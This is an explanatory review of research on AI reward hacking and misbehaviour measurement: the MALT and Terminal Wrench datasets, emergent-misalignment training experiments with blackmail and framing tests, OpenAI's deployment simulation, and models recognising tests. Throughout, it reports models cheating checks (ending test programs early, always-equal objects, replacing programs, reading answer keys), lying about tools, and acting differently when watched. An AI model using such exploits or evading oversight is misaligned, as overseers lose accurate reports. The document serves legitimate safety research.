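Even with perfect labels, the dataset wouldn't show how common misbehaviour is in any useful body of traffic. Odd scores are possible only on some tasks, and METR didn't choose runs for review at random. Almost a quarter of the presumed benign runs came from o1-preview, an older model with no labelled misbehaviour in the dataset, so adding or removing its transcripts would also change the overall rate without any model behaving differently.

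The errors would also distort tests of monitors. If a researcher treated all the unreviewed runs as benign, a perfect monitor would correctly flag the 494 mislabelled ones but appear to have a false-alarm rate of 6%. That rate is higher than METR's staff could handle. METR avoids this by testing monitors only on reviewed runs.

METR also says that a monitor could score well on MALT and still miss real risks, because the natural cases are few and fairly similar, and the prompted ones are often obvious. A more capable model might hide its intentions better, or sandbag in a way that looks exactly like honest failure. A monitor could also lose points on MALT without missing anything dangerous, by ignoring labelled behaviour that may be harmless, such as reasoning about the task.

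### Provoking the behaviour on purpose

Since natural cases of reward hacking are scarce, some researchers create situations that produce more cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built EvilGenie, a benchmark of programming problems where agents can easily hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files. They looked for cheating using hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited files. The judge worked well on clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Because every agent has the same opportunities to cheat and the researchers know how many attempts each one made at the problems, they can compare how readily agents cheat, which isn't possible with MALT's natural cases.

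Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, went further and told agents to pass the checks without solving the problem as intended. They added this instruction to 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for command-line agents. After more than 40,000 attempts, a language-model judge had found hacks in 395 tasks. The researchers attacked these again, checked some of the results by hand and confirmed that 331 were exploitable, or about 18% of the original pool. This is probably an underestimate, since other tasks may have flaws that the agents didn't find.

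The dataset contains 3,632 hacks, 2,352 honest runs without the instruction, and the attempts in which the instruction didn't lead to a hack. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Model told to cheat | Attempts | Cheated | Solved honestly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 61% | 9% | 30% |

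These figures don't show how often the models cheat unprompted. Opus 4.6 may have solved so many tasks honestly because it tends to avoid cheating, or because the honest solutions were easier for it than the exploits.

The hacks are much more varied than the natural cases in MALT. About 62% involved code that passed the tests but did no meaningful work. In 428 hacks, the agent replaced or altered programs or standard code that the task relied on, and in 529 it read the checking program or an answer key. A hack can belong to several categories.

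Bercovich and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognise the hacks when they removed some of the evidence.

| What the judge could read | AUROC | Hacks caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions, with mentions of hacking edited out of the reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

AUROC fell by only 0.05, but the share of hacks caught at a practical threshold fell by almost half, so reporting AUROC alone would have made the loss look minor.

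This result seems to conflict with METR's finding that hiding the reasoning mattered little for reward hacking. But METR had few hacks with visible reasoning to test, and Bercovich and colleagues removed all the agents' comments in the hardest version. The agents in *Terminal Wrench* may also have mentioned the instruction to cheat, which would give the judge a clue absent from natural cases. The honest runs used for comparison came from agents without that instruction, so a better comparison would use the 1,216 honest solutions by agents that had received it.

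Provoked hacks are especially useful for checking repairs, because researchers can try the same attack before and after a fix. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for exploits and another repairs the scorer. On KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast graphics-processor code, the repairs cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, they cut the success rate of documented exploits only from 50% to 39%, perhaps because each task has its own checks, so a repair to one doesn't necessarily help with another. Other researchers plant known flaws in Terminal Bench tasks, which makes hacks easy to count, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) acknowledges that this method detects only hacks that use the planted flaws.

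Researchers have since begun to combine natural and provoked cases. *RH-Detect* (2026) draws on MALT, *Terminal Wrench* and several other datasets for a single benchmark of reward-hacking detection. Such a benchmark needs to report results by source. Natural cases make up less than 3% of the confirmed hacks in MALT and *Terminal Wrench* combined, so a monitor could miss all of them and still catch 97% of the hacks.

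## Training experiments that reproduce reported reward hacking

Labelled transcripts show what a model did, but not what in its training led it to cheat or whether learning to cheat changed it in other ways. Researchers can study both by training a model on tasks with a known scoring flaw. Once the model has learned to exploit the flaw, they compare it with a copy trained the same way except with the flaw repaired.

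The main worry is emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour well outside the narrow tasks a model was trained on. If reward hacking can cause it, a model that learned to fake test results might also act against its users in other ways, and a flawed scorer would then be a bigger problem than the faked results alone.

### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in its production training environments became emergently misaligned. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because Claude's weights and training details are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK government's AI Security Institute to reproduce the result with open models and software.

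The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The four models trained were Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. The scorer had three deliberate flaws. A model could end the test program before it checked anything, return an object that counts as equal to every expected answer, or add a configuration file that reports failures as passes.

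Before this training, the original models never used the exploits unless the prompt described them. Golechha and colleagues therefore taught the models about the exploits in two ways. In the prompted runs, they described the exploits in the system prompt and told the model not to use them. In the document runs, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits. They then briefly trained the models to follow instructions before starting reinforcement learning, with prompts that did not mention the exploits.

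They then used four of Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Two consist of questions and two are role-plays. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes adapted versions of the role-plays. In the blackmail test, a company is about to install a system that detects misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use to stop the installation. In the framing test, a trading firm will give its AI more work if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model could fabricate evidence of a violation.

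The Institute's researchers dropped the other two tests because open models tended to dodge the question in one and couldn't decode the cipher in the other. They also replaced the original judges, which had marked gibberish and confusion as misaligned, with Claude Opus 4.6 and a stricter rule.

In the prompted runs, all four models learned to reward hack under most settings, despite the instruction not to. In the document runs, both Olmo models learned to reward hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for the most misaligned prompted runs and for every document run in which the model learned to hack. The KL penalty lowers a model's reward as it drifts from its original behaviour.

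| Source of knowledge | Run | General questions | Alignment questions | Blackmail | Framing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompt | Olmo 7B, KL penalty 0.02 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.3 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B, no KL penalty | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B, no KL penalty | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
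| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Each overall score is the sum of the four percentages divided by six, apparently because the two dropped tests still count as zeros. Dividing by four would make every overall score 50% higher. The framing test accounts for most of the misalignment. Without it, the first Olmo 7B document run would average 4%.

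Some of these responses might have been misaligned anyway, so the researchers also trained comparison models the same way with the exploits disabled. In the document runs, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own model.

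One of the researchers told a reader that Olmo 7B did not learn to hack when trained without the KL penalty, but an appendix reports similar hacking rates with and without it. If the researcher is right, hacking can't explain the 18% on the framing test in the first row of the table.

A configuration error gave some models both the documents and the prompt, and one Olmo 7B run then framed the colleague 71% of the time, the highest rate observed. In the same setting, GPT-OSS 120B was less misaligned after training than before.

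Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking was consistent but emergent misalignment was not. They are especially cautious about two side experiments. One tested inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable, in the hope that it won't come to see itself as a model that does bad things. Runs with these prompts had the highest rates on the two role-plays, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. But each prompt had only one run, and one of the researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates and somewhat wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

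In the other side experiment, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated. This reduced misalignment in a model that had learned to hack, even more than telling it to behave ethically did. The researchers are not confident in the effect because the differences and samples were small and they tested only two models.

### Clearer misalignment in a larger Llama model

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, described the exploits in the prompt, and repeated the training five times for each condition. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time. Misalignment rose as the hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting also worked here, keeping misalignment close to the level of models that hadn't hacked.

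They then tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful for finding flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. This unintended effect is a reason for caution about the Institute's document runs, although its documents were not meant to make hacking look good or bad.

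### Reward hacking without broader misalignment

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding environments. They gave the models no documents or descriptions of the exploits, so the models had to find the flaws by trial and error, starting with tasks chosen to encourage this.

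Both models became frequent reward hackers. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before a hack, while Kimi never stated its intent. Both also attempted hacks more often than before in unfamiliar environments, including a chess test where a model can win by cheating. In other environments, they tried one exploit and gave up, or missed opportunities that the researchers considered obvious.

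Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail test both before and after training. An automated audit found no significant differences between GPT-OSS before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and some inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character.

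They acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned. Kimi was hard to train, and GPT-OSS began producing random text near the end of its run, so they discarded that part of the run. They also say the result is almost no evidence against reward hacking leading to dangerous misalignment in future models.

### What could explain the difference

| | UK AI Security Institute | Yudelson and Ivanov |
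|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| How models learned of the exploits | Prompt, documents or both | Trial and error |
| Exploits | Three, each usable on any task | Many, some usable only on certain tasks |
| Tasks | Programming contests | Mostly software engineering |
| KL penalty | Varied in prompted runs, none in document runs | None |

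The choice of models probably matters a lot. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model in both studies, and the two teams' results for it hardly conflict. It showed a minimal increase in misalignment in the Institute's prompted runs, didn't learn to hack in the document runs, and became less misaligned when it had both the prompts and the documents. Most of the Institute's evidence for emergent misalignment comes from Olmo.

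Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the models are the main explanation, because both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. But they concede that a model might respond differently to reinforcement learning than to imitation.

Supplying the exploits in advance could also matter. A model may learn from documents that reward hacking is a recognised form of misconduct, and so come to act like a bad character in other ways once it hacks. The Institute's prompted runs show that documents aren't essential, but the prompt in those runs also named the exploits and forbade them. Yudelson and Ivanov added a strong prohibition partway through training. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and no broader misalignment appeared. This is a weak test, since the models had already learned to hack and never mentioned the prohibition in their reasoning.

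The two teams make opposite guesses about how the variety of exploits affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model given only three exploits can memorise them, and that a wider range would force it to learn something more general and so produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range and found less misalignment. They suggest that varied exploits may teach separate skills, while a few simple ones may teach a model to think of itself as a reward hacker. Training the same model once with three exploits and once with thirty would test this.

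The KL penalty is a less likely explanation. The Institute saw more misalignment without the penalty, so leaving it out should have increased misalignment in the other study. With the penalty, models more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This mismatch may also have made misalignment harder to detect.

A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post claimed that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment in this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

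### Cheating after ordinary training

All these experiments used tasks that researchers knew models could cheat on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) instead tested whether developers' own reinforcement learning had made their models more likely to cheat. The paper calls this behaviour specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

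The experiments use eight settings built to imitate tasks a deployed model might face or to pose simple multiple-choice questions. In one, a customer-service agent can withhold a feedback link from angry customers. In another, an email assistant can hide a message recommending a better assistant. The coding settings include problems with one incorrect test, which an honest solution would fail.

The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its starting value. The smallest rise was in Olmo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, between DeepSeek V3 and R1.

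The rate, averaged across models, rose in seven of the eight settings. The average relative increase was 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the five others. Much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems, which may explain the difference. Greater ability probably explains some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models had been rewarded for cheating in training or had picked up a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

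Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested this way cheated more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at high effort.

Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced cheating in all of them except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. Developers can only write such an instruction for an exploit they already know about, so the benefit in real use would probably be smaller.

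### How much carries over to the original failure

Many models can learn to cheat when trained with a flawed scorer. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four other open models, besides the six in the experiments described above, with the Institute's three exploits available. All four learned to hack. A developer who finds such a flaw therefore has good reason to fix it before training, even if no model has exploited it yet.

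The hacking rates are much less informative about deployed models. When honest solutions are rare or the tests are wrong, cheating may be almost the only way to earn a reward. The Institute's researchers also had to encourage the models in the document runs to try more varied answers before they learned to hack. In ordinary training, a model can earn many rewards honestly and may find an exploit late or never.

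When hacking begins also varies from one training run to another. *SimHack* (2026) analyses 325 reinforcement learning runs with 33 training recipes and finds that the timing depends on the recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. For example, letting the model make more attempts at each problem makes hacking begin earlier. One reconstruction therefore can't show how quickly the deployed model learned to hack.

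A patch may not show where a model's reward hacking came from. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that a model can learn reward hacking by imitation if as little as 1% of its fine-tuning examples contain it. The behavior then resurfaces during reinforcement learning and spreads to other kinds of task. Two models with the same behavior could therefore have learned it in different ways, and fixing the scorer would leave the contaminated examples in place.

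Reconstructions are also limited to exploits that someone has already noticed. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it used one of three known exploits, passed the flawed scorer and failed a stricter one. Their Qwen models also learned to hardcode expected answers, but this was not one of the three exploits and it passed the stricter scorer, so it was not counted. It closely resembles the special-casing that Anthropic had already reported publicly in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

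Letting models find their own exploits reduces this problem. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment in which they believed no single exploit would work on every task. GPT-OSS found one anyway, by replacing a program the tests relied on with a dummy that always reported success. They could add this exploit to their list only because they had looked at what the model was doing, not just how often it used the hacks they expected.

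## Deployment logs, and how caught failures compare with a random sample

Training experiments can show how a model might have learned to misbehave, but not how often it misbehaves in use. The best evidence of that frequency is the developer's log of real conversations. A developer can keep the prompts that once caused misbehaviour and try them on each new model, or it can take a random sample of all traffic and see how the new model would respond. OpenAI has done both with the same models, which allows a direct comparison of the results.

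### Keeping the failures or sampling everything

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are conversations from real use in which its earlier models gave bad answers. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says OpenAI introduced them because its models had nearly stopped failing its older tests. The card also warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.

Such prompts are an efficient way to find failures. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment, but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 turns of real traffic. To collect 100 failures, a tester would need about 480 Challenging Prompts or about 158,000 random turns. However, like Gray Swan's benchmarks, the Challenging Prompts include only prompts that an older model failed on, so they may miss failures that first appear in a new model.

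A random sample covers whatever people ask, including things nobody thought to test, and the share of bad answers in it is a direct estimate of their prevalence. The drawback is that almost all of the sampled conversations are harmless.

Some methods fall between collecting caught failures and sampling at random. OpenAI has used models to search old conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. The gain is modest, and the search would probably miss sycophancy because people tend to enjoy flattery.

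### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses a random sample to forecast a new model's behaviour:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
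2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers settle the list of categories and freeze the instructions for the model that grades the replies.
5. The share of replies in each category becomes the forecast for that category.
6. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

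Suppose someone has spent three turns planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asks what the flights will cost in total. The simulation keeps the conversation through that question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. It stops there, so it can't show how the user and the new model would have influenced each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying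 about a tool's results.

GPT-5 graded the replies before and after release. This makes the rates comparable, but a failure that the grader can't recognise will be missing from both, and the forecast will still look accurate. Some categories depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as containing fabricated facts if the model presents something as true when its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If future models stop writing such things down, the measured rate will fall whether or not they have become more honest.

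The sample also included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API (OpenAI's service for building models into other software) and the coding agent Codex. Failure rates in the excluded traffic could be quite different, because people may prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects and agents can fail in ways that a chatbot can't.

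### Predicting which failures become more common

Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict which failures would become more or less common with a new model. They compared GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with their immediate predecessors. Challenging Prompts cover only nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content, so there are 27 comparisons across the three releases.

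In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 92% of these, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 54%.

| New model | Large changes | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 |

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers made the predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors were on extremism, where no model gave a disallowed answer to any prompt. The test therefore predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

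The simulation's predictions about extremism rested on very few cases. For GPT-5.4 it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 turns, or one extra case per 200,000 turns. Still, the real rate rose more than fivefold while the score on the Challenging Prompts stayed perfect, and a test that no model fails can't show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

The Challenging Prompts got nine of the 14 smaller changes right, and the simulation got eight. This difference probably means little, because some of the changes were tiny. For example, the self-harm rate went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

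When the researchers included the other categories, such as lying about tools, the simulation was right about 84% of the large changes. There are no Challenging Prompts for dishonesty, so there is nothing to compare this figure with.

### Predicting the rates

Predicting the actual rate is more useful than predicting whether it will rise or fall, but harder to get right. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The other converted scores on the Challenging Prompts into rates, using the relationship between the two in GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which provided only three data points per category. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 turns.

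| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | No change | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
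| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

Non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud, shows how a collection of old failures can mislead. The share of disallowed answers to the Challenging Prompts in this category fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, so the forecast was a rate close to zero. However, the rate on requests people were actually making hardly changed. OpenAI may have fixed the kinds of request in the collection, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

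Before looking at the results, the researchers registered the tests they would use to decide which forecast was best. They scored each forecast with

score = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q is the rate they later observed. The score is lowest when p equals q, and it rises steeply when a forecast is far too low. They averaged the scores across categories and tested whether the simulation's average was better than each alternative's.

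The results changed as the researchers revised their work. They registered their first forecasts in March 2026, around the time of the release. In April, still before seeing the results, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors that had both made the simulation look better than it was. One was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The table shows the p-value (the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better) at each stage.

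| Stage | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts, with a lower score in six of the nine categories, but the evidence is weak. The researchers say the final result isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

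The researchers found no evidence that the simulation was better overall than assuming no change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts, and better by almost as much on lying about tools. Without the fabricated-facts category, it would have had the better average.

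The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The no-change forecast is easier to beat in these categories because it is bound to be wrong by at least that factor. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, although it is reasonable to care most about the ones that do.

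OpenAI reports that the median error across all 60 forecasts for the three releases was a factor of 1.5. The correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast would have a fairly high correlation.

### The case of calculator hacking

Calculator hacking (passing off arithmetic done in the browser as a search) first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. Their automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment, so OpenAI could have used the audit to detect it before release.

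This is an advantage of random sampling. Nobody could have collected prompts that caused calculator hacking before a model had started doing it. The conversations in the simulation came from GPT-5, and the behaviour appeared only when GPT-5.1 wrote the replies. Still, this is one success, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. The researchers calculated that 700,000 conversations would very probably include at least ten cases of any behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of them. However, they had to assume that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases, and their only direct evidence of how well it detects new behaviours is calculator hacking.

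The simulation did much worse at forecasting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for that model.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

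The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in production, which they say they have since fixed. Their explanation is plausible, but the fix has not yet been tested on new forecasts. They also think using only the most recent conversations would help, because rates often changed more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next.

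These errors matter because OpenAI used early forecasts when it released GPT-5.4. In the system card, it treated them as an additional sign that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. In the traffic after release, calculator hacking and lying about tools were both about three times as common as with GPT-5.2. These behaviours are rare and fairly mild, so the increase may not be serious, but a developer would want to know about it before release.

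### Simulating agents

To simulate an agent, researchers also have to recreate the systems it works with. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees.

They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

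- the record of what happened in the original session
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated one passed as real 11.6% of the time without any of this help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would give.

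When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but don't report whether these came true. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so the method may work less well for agents whose surroundings are harder to reconstruct.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

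Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognise different tests. They had GPT-5.2 work through real conversations, simulated ones and a range of ordinary tests, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work. The figures are percentages.

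| Source | Identified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Scheming tests | 100.0 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.0 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.0 | 0 | 29.1 |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5 | 0 | 16.9 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

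Most of the tests were recognizable by their format, such as a prompt that read like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test without thinking about it while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of the mathematics problems as tests, but it rarely reasoned about grading while solving them. In the scheming tests, which check whether a model will deceive or sabotage, how often GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test varied widely. One test about sabotaging a safety evaluation supplied more than half of the samples, and GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 44% of that test's samples. In most of the other scheming tests, it did so in fewer than 5% of samples.

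The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations. OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. The results are therefore a good reason to build tests from logs instead of inventing them, but not to prefer random samples to collected failures.

A developer who turns each caught failure into a test, and keeps training until the model passes, may also end up selecting a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to notice. OpenAI raises this possibility in a study of metagaming. During part of the training of its o3 model, the share of answers to alignment tests that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of the training included no alignment tests. The study doesn't show that tests built from caught failures have had this effect. A random sample of old traffic is less likely to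 encourage such behavior, as long as the developer uses the sample to measure the model and not to train it.

### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Only OpenAI can sample its private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection called WildChat could replace them. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish them. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each.

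Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is useful for an outsider with no other source, but it wouldn't settle a close comparison between two models.

Outsiders also can't see the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that hiding the reasoning reduced accuracy most for estimates of how often a model conceals its uncertainty. This makes sense, because a confident answer doesn't show whether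 the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that GPT-5.1 shows calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the one in real use, even though this failure didn't exist when people wrote those conversations. But WildChat did much worse on the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, which is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 2.44 in the main study. The companion study included two more models and used raw ratios, which become very large when one rate is close to zero. These differences may explain much of the gap.

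WildChat's conversations are also short and old. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A researcher with 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once only if it occurs at least about three times per 100,000.

A public collection of prompts makes it possible to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models with scores from both methods, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a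 different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### What hard prompts still do better

Random samples often miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Even a failure that rare can be serious, such as helping someone build a weapon, so developers still need red-teaming and tests that deliberately look for it.

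Old traffic also provides little information about attacks that people haven't tried yet. It won't include jailbreaks invented after the sample was taken, and a more capable model may attract users who want things that its predecessor couldn't do.

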